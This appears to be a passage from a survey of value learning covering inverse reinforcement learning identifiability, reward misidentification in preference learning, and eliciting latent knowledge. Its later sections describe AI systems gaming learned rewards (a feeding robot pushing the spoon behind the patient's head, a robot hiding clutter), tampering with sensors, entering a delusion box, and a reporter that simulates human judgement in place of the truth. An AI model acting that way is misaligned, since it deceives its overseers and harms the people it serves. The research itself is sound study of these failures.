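A learner trained on human writing is in a better position to share people's concepts. Suppose two large groups of people rate the same thousand actions for harm, and their average ratings nearly match. Either group's ratings are then enough to recover what people in general call harmful, so this concept of harm is a good candidate for an approximate natural latent in human text. If the groups came from societies with different views of harm, their averages would differ, and a learner might form two concepts or an average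 that neither society accepts. A learner that formed the right concept might still not act on it.

### Inferring rewards when a person misses a door

Designers can also deliberately try to match a system's concepts to a person's. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues studied what happens when a system learns from a person's behaviour without sharing their concepts. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their actions.

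In one example, Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she does know will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The standard method searches for rewards that would make a person's route sensible given how the world really works. Rane and colleagues' method considers pairs of a reward function and a construal, a simplified picture of the task that the person might be using. It gives a pair more weight if someone with those rewards and that picture would probably have taken the observed route.

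They tested both methods in three small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks had pale notches that a person could walk through. In the hardest scenario, a simulated walker preferred pink but treated every block as solid, and in two of the mazes pink was reachable only through a notch. The walker therefore went to pink once and to yellow twice. The standard method inferred with high confidence that yellow was worth more, while the joint method correctly inferred that pink was.

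The joint method could do this because pink was open to everyone in one of the mazes. Someone who preferred yellow would not have gone to pink in that maze, and someone who preferred pink and understood notches would have gone to pink in all three. If notches had been the only way to pink in every maze, a walker who didn't understand them would have gone to yellow whichever goal they preferred. Modelling the walker's concepts would then have shown that either preference was possible, but not which one the walker had.

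One hundred people watched the same routes and answered the same questions. In the hard scenario, 70% correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, and in each of the other three, at least 98% inferred the right preference. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the standard method's. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, so the standard method's failure in the hard scenario is much better evidence than the difference between the correlations.

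Rane and colleagues also give a formula for how much reward a learner might lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γRD / (1 − γ)².

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, R is the largest reward for a single step, and D measures how far the person's beliefs about any action's effects differ from reality, up to a maximum of 2. If γ is 0.9 and the person thinks an open door is locked, D is 2 and the limit is 180R. But with that γ, the total rewards from any two ways of acting can differ by at most 20R. The formula doesn't rule out a serious loss, but it doesn't show that one will occur, so the argument depends mostly on the mazes.

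The experiment also made the problem much easier than it usually is. The designers knew that the walker might miss the notches, and they gave the system only two construals to choose between. Outside a maze, a person's picture of a situation could differ from the system's in countless ways. Failing to notice a door is also not quite the same as having a different concept. Alice and the observer agree about what a door is and disagree only about whether this one is open. The mazes don't test disagreements about concepts, such as when two people may agree on every fact about teasing but disagree about whether it counts as harm.

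### Learning values with human-like similarities

Wynn and colleagues tested whether a system learns value judgements better when its measures of similarity between actions are closer to people's. They used 50 actions adapted from a published collection of moral examples. For each of ten kinds of judgement, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were, giving more than 20 answers for each of the 1,225 pairs.

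The experiment then had three steps:

1. A simple learner received a fixed table of similarities from one of the 20 language models. It could not change the table, only learn which actions scored well.
2. For 1,000 turns, the learner chose one of ten available actions and received a score close to the average human rating. Only 25 of the 50 actions appeared in this phase. A choice with a rating below 50 counted as bad.
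3. The learner then chose among the other 25 actions without any further feedback.

Learners whose tables were closer to human similarities generally scored better on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues also compared a table of the human similarities with one based only on the length of each description.

| Judgement | Correlation between human-likeness and score on new actions | Bad choices per 1,000 with human similarities | Bad choices per 1,000 with length similarities |
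|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.35 | 3 | 430 |
| Morality | 0.63 | 18 | 438 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 32 | 552 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 75 | 547 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 75 | 561 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 144 | 574 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 266 | 641 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 268 | 572 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 398 | 578 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 410 | 562 |

Human similarities did better than description length for every judgement, but a learner using them still made a bad choice about 40% of the time when it tried to pick compassionate or enjoyable actions. This may be partly because fewer of the available actions scored well on those scales. More human-like language models did better on new actions for every judgement except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that this is because what counts as difficult varies from person to person.

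The results on safety during learning are mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like tables made slightly more bad choices in the first phase. Wynn and colleagues explain that these were mostly actions rated just below 50, and that the same learners chose far fewer of the worst actions. The cut-off at 50 therefore hides some of the benefit. In simulations with artificial scores, learners whose tables were wrong enough did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity.

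The reported p-values overstate how certain the pattern is. Correlations as small as 0.13 have p-values below 0.0001, which is impossible with only 20 language models. The tests must have counted repeated runs with the same model as separate observations, so they provide much weaker evidence about other models. Gradually blending each model's table with the human one was a better test of cause and effect, and it improved every model's performance.

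Human similarities might also help partly because they give the learner some moral information before its first score. People may consider stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver similar because both are wrong. Wynn and colleagues argue that similarity helps even when it isn't directly correlated with the value being learned. The large differences between rows of the table fit this claim, since the same similarities were used for all ten judgements. But the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of human-like features from the benefit of moral information.

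The benefit of human-like similarity was small for language models that already know a lot about human morality. Wynn and colleagues let nine models available by 2024 choose actions directly, with earlier scores listed in the prompt. Most averaged less than one immoral choice during learning, and the correlation between human-like similarity and average score was 0.1. The task was too easy for these models to show how much human-like similarity would matter in a harder task.

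Fifty short descriptions also leave out the situations where a wrong concept does the most harm. The learner could only choose from a list, so it couldn't search for actions that its similarity judgments overrated but people would reject. The stated aim was to adapt systems to individuals, but averaging the ratings removed disagreement between people. The raters were all English-speaking internet users in the United States.

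### Getting features from what people look at

Collecting people's similarity judgments takes a lot of work. Fifty actions make 1,225 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, found that the choices people make while they browse are an easier source of information to collect.

Dennler and colleagues asked 25 people to design signals for a small household robot that finds lost objects. The participants could choose from 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements, and try any of them on the robot. A person who wanted the robot to act like a dog might try several barks and ignore the chimes. The researchers took trying a behaviour as a sign that it had something the person cared about. They trained a network so that behaviours a person tried from the same set of options had similar features, and behaviours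 the person ignored had different features from the ones they tried.

In a follow-up test of the features, 42 new people ranked behaviours so that the system could learn their preferences. The features captured these preferences better, and with fewer answers from each person, than features that a network had learned from the behaviours alone. They also used fewer dimensions and were better suited to methods for explaining the system's choices.

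The new people had different tastes from the first 25, so the system had learned distinctions that mattered to both groups, such as how dog-like a sound is, and could fill in each person's preferences later. This works when people notice what matters while they browse. Dennler and colleagues assumed that every behaviour in the collection would do its job without errors, so nobody had to recognise a dangerous one. If some sounds upset babies but none of the 25 people had a baby at home, their choices would not train the network to distinguish those sounds from the others.

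## Inferring preferences from behaviour

A robot that watches someone tidy a room can see which books they pick up and where they put them, but not how much they care about a clear floor. Inverse reinforcement learning, the method in the coffee and maze examples, searches for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour. A system could simply copy the person instead, but then it couldn't do better than they do, and it may fail in a room they never tidied.

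Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed an agent that always acts optimally for its reward function. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### Many rewards for the same best behaviour

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one that earns as much reward as possible. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere, so that function can explain any behaviour. Ng and Russell responded by picking, from the reward functions that fit the observed policy, one that makes it beat other policies by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but it is an inductive bias that the designers chose without any support from the behaviour itself.

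Many of the other rewards that fit are less obviously silly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards each kind of evidence fails to distinguish, even with unlimited data. Three ways of changing a reward leave the best behaviour in a given environment as it was:

- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
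- Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.
- Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor for future rewards, as before.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. Entering the kitchen then adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. Someone who walks in and straight out gains 9 and loses 10 one step later, which counts as 9 after discounting, so the two cancel. The total is still zero if the person stays longer, because each extra step in the kitchen subtracts 1. The same behaviour is therefore optimal under this reward function as under the original, although a designer who read it might think that the person loves kitchens.

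Optimal behaviour narrows down the reward even less. If a perfectly rational person always takes cake over salad, cake might be slightly better for them or a thousand times better. A person who makes mistakes can reveal more. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Small mistakes are then more common than big ones, so an observer can infer how bad a mistake is from how often the person makes it. Skalse and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such a person determines the reward up to redistribution and potential shaping, provided the observer knows how noisy the person is.

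None of this matters if all the remaining rewards lead to the same actions. A system that only has to act in the environment where it learned can pick any of them.

### What more environments can settle

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and a system that has to act in a new environment may not be able to ignore the differences between them. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that is late half the time, although walking is worth 1 to them. Arriving on time might be worth 4 and arriving late 0, or the reverse. Both rewards explain the choice, because the bus is worth 2 on average under either one. In a city where the bus is always late, walking is better under the first reward and the bus is better under the second.

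Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the evidence does not rule out redistribution, the learned reward could favour any action wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. The result requires that the reward can depend on where an action leads, as it does for the commuter.

Watching a person in a second environment can show which of several possible preferences explains their behaviour in the first. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh separate ambiguities that an observer can remove by watching behaviour in more environments from those that come only from how the reward is written, such as its scale. If the observer can choose any environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments.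 Most earlier work used only one environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the ambiguity remains in a single environment even when a person and a machine act in it together and the person can try to correct the machine.

Potential shaping is harder to remove, because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. But someone who discounts the future more heavily would behave differently. With γ at 0.5, the kitchen reward still gives 9 for entering, while leaving one step later subtracts only 5 after discounting, so the person would make detours through the kitchen. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for a noisily rational agent, behaviour under two discount factors recovers the reward up to a constant. Behaviour in sufficiently different environments can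 also do this if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. For a perfectly rational agent with a known discount factor, the ambiguity that remains after the observer has seen it act in enough environments is harmless.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge how long a job will take. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational a person is. They describe the person by two things: a reward function R and a planner p, which is the procedure, rational or not, that turns the reward into a policy π. A pair fits if

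p(R) = π.

To separate this problem from a shortage of data, they assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. So if nothing limits the planner, behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

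Suppose a person always picks cake over salad. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | cake |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | salad |
| Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | either |
| Takes the highest reward unless something sweet is on offer | 0 | 1 | salad |

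Every pair predicts that the person will take cake tomorrow, in this restaurant or any other. Anyone who has tried to eat less sugar will recognise the last pair, but observing more meals will not distinguish it from the others. Suppose the person also asks friends to keep cake out of the house. This request does not settle the question either, although most people would take it as good evidence that the person would rather eat salad. A planner that ignores rewards can produce the same request, and so can a perfectly rational planner if making the request is itself rewarding.

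Guessing wrong can lead to a loss close to the largest possible. If rewards run from −1 to 1, a helper that always serves cake could lose 2 points per meal, because cake might be worth −1 and salad 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them cuts the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

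They compare the result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. An observer can know everything a person does and still not know which parts of that behaviour count as mistakes.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

No-free-lunch theorems usually lose their force once a learner prefers simple hypotheses, and the planner that ignores rewards looks like a cheat that such a preference should exclude. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't. They measure a pair by its description length and consider three degenerate pairs, which are general versions of the first three rows of the table:

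- The fully rational pair has a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does in each state and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest reward.
- The fully anti-rational pair reverses both parts. The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the lowest reward.
- The indifferent pair has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that produces the person's policy regardless.

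The argument then has three steps:

1. Running the planner of any fitting pair on its reward gives the policy. A short program can do this, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
2. Short programs can also turn a description of the policy into each of the degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore only slightly longer than the policy, which makes them about as short as any fitting pair can be.

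For example, suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe and each of these short programs takes 50. Every pair that fits the policy then takes at least 9,950 bits, and the degenerate pairs take at most 10,050. If describing what the person really wants and all their biases took 10,500 bits, a simplicity prior would give each degenerate pair at least 2^450 times the probability of that description.

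A system that adopted the fully rational pair would treat every mistake as a preference. If a person often typed "teh", the system would infer that they wanted "teh", and a word processor trying to help them would not correct it.

Simplicity would also hardly favour the true planner and reward over a pair in which the person wants the exact opposite, even if the true pair were the shortest of all. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), and adding two minus signs takes only a few bits.

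These results depend on the language used to measure description length. In an artificial language in which the true pair has the shortest program, choosing the simplest pair would identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a language in which the basic steps, such as taking a maximum or changing a sign, are short. Any ordinary programming language meets this condition.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures, with informal arguments but no proof, that the true pair of planner and reward takes much longer to describe than the degenerate pairs. A realistic planner has to specify the size of each bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same actions differently, and one person's account of their own values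 can change with the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes without finding one. The conjecture seems likely, but the case against using simplicity to infer preferences doesn't depend on it, because the result about opposite rewards holds either way.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs remain simple when complexity includes computing time as well as length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't exclude them, because each degenerate pair has at least one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the fully rational pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

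### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Most inverse reinforcement learning resolves this ambiguity by assuming a planner that is optimal or noisily rational. This excludes the anti-rational and indifferent pairs, but it also excludes the person who wants salad and gives in to cake every time. A noisily rational person chooses the best option more often than any other, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality will always conclude that someone who keeps choosing cake wants cake.

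*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late after several sleepless nights. People recognise this as poor planning. An observer who assumed that the student overvalued immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. A machine with that belief could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

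Later theoretical results suggest that such errors are hard to avoid. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 proof that assuming the wrong planner almost always leads to the wrong reward. It also cites a 2023 proof that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the planner can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. These worst-case results don't show how large the errors usually are.

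### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the planner from data instead. They assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal. Suppose an observer knows that someone wants to win at chess and sees them repeatedly lose games by grabbing a pawn. The observer could learn that this person is short-sighted and allow for it when inferring their food preferences from what they eat. This works only if the person is short-sighted about food in the same way.

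The experiments used simulated people on maps of 14 by 14 squares, where seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some acted optimally. Others gave in to small rewards along the way, took detours to avoid temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto a neighbouring square. Shah and colleagues also made a noisy version of each.

When the observer knew some of the rewards, the system trained a neural network to imitate the planner on 7,000 maps with known rewards. It then searched for the rewards on 1,000 other maps that would make this network reproduce the observed behaviour. When the observer knew none, the network first learned to imitate an optimal planner, and the system then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it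 could earn. Averaging the published scores over each group gives:

| How the system modelled the planner | People without noise | Noisy people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes a noisily rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts as optimal and then adapts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
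| Network that adapts from a random start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact model of a near-optimal planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner helps, but much less than replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurts. Their scores support this for people who act without noise: the exact model reached 96% and the networks at most 87%. But for noisy people, the exact model did far worse than the learned ones.

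The network that adapted from a random start is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It started with no assumption that the simulated people were competent, and its inferred rewards were almost worthless. It scored the same 2.6% for every kind of person, which suggests that the planner had absorbed all the information about behaviour while the rewards barely changed from their starting values. Yet it predicted the optimal person's actions on maps with rearranged walls with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the network that started as optimal. A designer who chose between the two by how well they predicted people would therefore have picked the one with the worse inferred rewards.

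### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer and colleagues infer rewards from behaviour without using a planner. Their method needs a set of tasks with recorded behaviour and known true rewards. One network turns the behaviour into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of any state. The behaviour only has to indicate what the person wants, so it can be a poor attempt at the task or just a gesture, such as pointing.

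In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place, but the examples only showed an arm reaching towards that place. A score of 1 meant that the object reached its goal, and 0 meant that it got no closer. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the examples scored 0 or less. The method also worked when demonstrators always reached for the wrong point, as long as the right point could be inferred from it. For every kind of simulated person on Shah's maps, it matched or beat the network trained on known rewards.

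With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward is guaranteed in theory to approach the average of the actual rewards of people who behave the same way. Suppose half of those who always take cake want cake and half want salad, and their behaviour is otherwise identical. The method would then give the two foods equal rewards, which is the best available guess but doesn't match anyone's actual preferences.

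The guarantee also requires the people a system meets later to behave like those in its training data. If every habitual cake-eater in training wanted cake, the system would misread a dieter with the same habit. In the experiments, incomplete labels caused most of the failures. When the labelled states didn't cover everything a robot might try, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the robot could exploit. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the pick-and-place score from poor demonstrations fell to 0.02.

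A simulator can supply millions of true rewards, but no such record exists for people. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating rewards from annotations, comparisons or facial expressions, and leave this as an open problem. These are also forms of behaviour, so the designers would again have to make assumptions about how people's preferences affect what they do. For example, someone who smiles at a cake they regret ordering would give the system a wrong label.

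### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody could learn from behaviour alone. People must already have some, since they constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. One such assumption is that people are nearly rational, and another is that a set of reward labels can be trusted. The maze experiment by Rane and colleagues also relied on one, that a walker's errors came from failing to notice notches.

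A learning system could infer preferences from how a person reaches a decision as well as from the decision itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice can call Bob's bet or fold. Her cards are very strong, but Bob is acting as if his are better. She calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his manner, that she will. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If an observer could see that she estimated her odds from the cards and called because they were good, it would be natural to conclude that she wants to win.

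That conclusion assumes the observer can tell which part of her reasoning represents the chance of winning. In a computer program, the variable names might identify that part. Nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain, and even with labels the observer would need a rule for inferring what she wants from how she reasons.

Human writing contains many descriptions of people who eat cake and wish they hadn't. A language model trained on this writing learns much of what people assume about each other, and can probably infer preferences far better than any system from 2017. The theorem still applies, because writing is also behaviour, and inferring preferences from it assumes that what people write about their wants and mistakes is mostly true. That assumption seems reasonable, though people from different cultures or with different histories would supply different versions of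 it.

Assumptions about a person also affect how much a machine should defer to them. If it concludes that someone wants salad but can't resist cake, it can increase that person's reward by locking the cake away. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a person is not fully rational, a machine that maximises the person's reward gets more of it by taking decisions away from them. Their account of planners and rewards does not represent a person's interest in deciding for themselves.

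### What comparisons can identify

Asking people to compare two outcomes avoids some of these problems, since a person doesn't have to be able to do a task well to say which attempt was better. Most systems that learn from comparisons assume that people choose between A and B with the probability

P(A over B) = e^(βG(A)) / (e^(βG(A)) + e^(βG(B))),

where G is the total reward of an outcome and β measures how consistent the person is. If β is 1, a person picks an outcome that is 1 point better 73% of the time, and one that is 2 points better 88% of the time.

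Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this model with unlimited data and a known β, comparisons between pieces of behaviour of any length, down to single steps, determine the reward for every possible move in the environment. If people compare only complete attempts, their answers determine the reward only up to some potential shaping, which does not change the best policy.

A person who never made a mistake would reveal less about their preferences than one who occasionally did. If someone always ranks cake above fruit and fruit above salad, the observer learns the order but not how strong each preference is. The observer couldn't tell whether this person would prefer fruit to a coin toss between cake and salad, so a system relying on these answers might choose badly wherever its actions have uncertain results. Occasional mistakes show how close two options are in value, but only if the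 person answers the same question many times and errs in exactly the way the formula describes.

The formula is also a planner, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to comparisons as well. If someone always picked the worse option, the formula would infer their reward with its sign reversed.

### Learned rewards that pass the test and fail the task

A reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons can judge nearly all of them correctly and still make a robot behave disastrously when the robot is trained to maximise its reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave the first systematic account of this failure, which they call reward misidentification, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks in which they knew the true reward. A computer generated attempts of varying quality and labelled 52,326 pairs according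 to the true reward, so the labels contained no human error. A network learned a reward function from these labels, and a robot then trained to maximise the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

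In the feeding task, the robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth, and nearly every attempt in the data approached from the front. If the spoon's position is measured as its distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it, then "close to zero" and "as low as possible" rank all positions in front of the mouth in the same order. The network learned something like "as low as possible", so the robot pushed the spoon past the mouth and even behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it gave a high score to an arm that folded and then spun very fast, so the robot learned to do that.

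The robots did optimise the learned reward. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 on it, while the robot trained on the true reward scored only 124 on the same measure. The search had found behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons, and the learned and intended rewards disagreed about that behaviour. As in the tank story, held-out examples couldn't reveal this disagreement, and some models with over 99% accuracy also produced poor behaviour.

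Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. The reaching network received the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, which had no effect on the true reward, and performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed these inputs. But they could do this only because they knew which inputs didn't matter. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats the problem as a case of causal confusion, another name for reliance on spurious features.

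Language models trained on human comparisons have the same weakness. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models often rely on the length of a response or on whether it agrees with the user. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help in direct preference optimisation, a common method that adjusts a language model to fit comparisons without training a separate reward model. The model can learn to rely on a spurious feature such as length either because the preferred responses are longer on average or because differences in length go along with differences in quality. Both patterns come from the source of the comparisons, so more comparisons from that source would have them too.

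Moya and colleagues study adding ties to the training data as a remedy. A tie pairs a response with a version that is equally good but differs in the spurious feature, such as the same answer padded with empty phrases, and a coin toss decides which one counts as the winner. The average penalty for a tie is lowest, at about 0.69, when the model gives both versions the same score, and rises to about 1.13 when the scores differ by 2. Training on ties therefore pushes the model towards ignoring padding.

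This push is proportional to tanh(m/2), so it is more than seven times as strong for a tie with a difference of 2 as for an otherwise identical tie with a difference of 0.2. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent. Moya and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the ties with the largest differences, which doesn't require knowing how the model represents padding. They prove that this is the best choice on average among methods that use only the differences, for a simple type of model and under fairly strong assumptions about the pool of ties. In tests that included large language models, ties selected this way reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties.

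Someone still has to know that padding adds nothing. To try to avoid relying on this knowledge, Ng and colleagues assume that hidden spurious and non-spurious factors together produce each text. They prove that a system can then recover the non-spurious factors even without a stand-in for the spurious ones. Their method made reward models more reliable in tests on artificial and real data, but the guarantee holds only where the assumption does. Ties don't require this assumption, and they work well for padding because a designer can add it without changing an answer's quality. Writing two equally good answers that differ only in how good they look is much harder, because a person has to judge whether they are equally good.

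## Telling what is good from what the rater would approve

All the remedies for spurious features rely on someone who can recognise the right answer, so they can't rule out the hypothesis that the labels track that person's judgement. Suppose a rater, the person who gives feedback, labels rooms as tidy or untidy. Any mistaken labels will contradict the rule "the room is tidy", but every label will fit the rule "the rater would call the room tidy", because the labels record what the rater called each room.

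The two rules disagree only about rooms that would fool the rater, such as one with all the clutter pushed under the bed. If the rater never sees such a room, the labels don't distinguish the rules. If the rater sees one and labels it tidy, the label is evidence for the wrong rule. With enough such mistakes, even a learner that prefers short rules will favour the rule about the rater, provided that the rule predicts the mistakes. It can predict those that come from never looking under beds, but not accidental slips. A cleaning robot that searches for the easiest way to earn the label "tidy" may well learn to push clutter under the bed.

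### Sandwiches and sensors

Taylor and colleagues describe the same ambiguity as one between goals about the world and goals about sensors. Their example is a system that should put food in a room. Its designers might place various objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good. Or they might have a person in the room press a button, which delivers a reward, whenever there is food. Two states of the world then satisfy every sensor:

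- In state A, the system has put a sandwich in the room.
- In state B, it has put a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the same weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.

More sensors would make state B harder to reach, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for a highly capable system. They want a goal that gives a low score to fooling all the sensors at once, even if the system could do it. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had shown that an agent can sometimes treat its reward signals as evidence about what people want, rather than as the thing to maximise. But its designers still have to choose how it represents the world and which goals it considers likely beforehand, so they need a good prior.

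Taylor and colleagues suggest getting the goal from a known example:

1. The system learns a model of the world that describes each possible state s in great detail.
2. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the system observes. The state that the system then infers becomes the goal state G.
3. The system learns a function φ that reduces each state to a short list of numbers, its features.
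4. Each state gets the score U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖, which is higher the closer its features are to those of G.

Whether this works depends on φ. If the features only summarise the current readings, state B scores as well as state A. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose features that make it easy to predict future observations after any action. If the camera moves to one side, it still shows a sandwich in state A but shows a sheet of paper in state B. Features that predict this should differ between the two states, and B should score lower.

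This version fails in a third state. In state C, the system has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a virtual world it programmed, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau called a delusion box. The virtual sandwich looks right from every angle, so all future observations match those in state A. Features that only predict observations will therefore place C next to A. Taylor and colleagues admit that making a sandwich is easier than programming a convincing world, but the box becomes more attractive as the real task gets harder.

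Their fix takes earlier states into account. Just before it enters the box, the system could still turn back and see an empty table, so the features of that earlier state are far from those of A. If features can change only slowly, C must stay close to the earlier state and therefore far from A. For example, if the earlier state is 10 units from A and one step can change the features by at most 1, then C is at least 9 units from A.

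Taylor and colleagues suggest exploring this idea but do not prove or test it. One weakness is that the limit applies to each step, so ten steps inside the box could be enough to reach A. Delivering a real sandwich also changes an empty room into one with food, so a limit strict enough to exclude the box might penalise success as well.

### Asking the predictor

A system that plans such tricks has to predict their results, so something inside it presumably distinguishes the sandwich from the photograph. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a system to report information that it represents internally but people can't see.

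In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a plan, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they would rate highly. Some highly rated plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor still predicts the video correctly for these plans, which would be very hard unless it represented the tampering in some form.

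The designers add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters fit these answers:

- The direct translator reports what the predictor's model of the world implies. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault.
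- The human simulator takes only the plan and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

When a robber steals the diamond and leaves a perfect fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Any mistakes in the training labels favour the simulator, as with the tidy rooms.

Better labels solve only part of the problem. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. Someone operating the vault by hand could exploit one that a person watching only the video might miss, and then label the result. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get some of these labels wrong. A reporter that simulates a viewer who checks for all hundred flaws would get them right, but would still miss an attack that depends on physics nobody knows. If AI assistants help the operator, a reporter could still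 fit the labels by simulating what a person with the best available help would conclude. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for an inductive bias that would favour the translator when both reporters fit every label.

### Biases towards the translator

They rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one plausible situation in which it would fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that a bias can fail, but not that it usually would.

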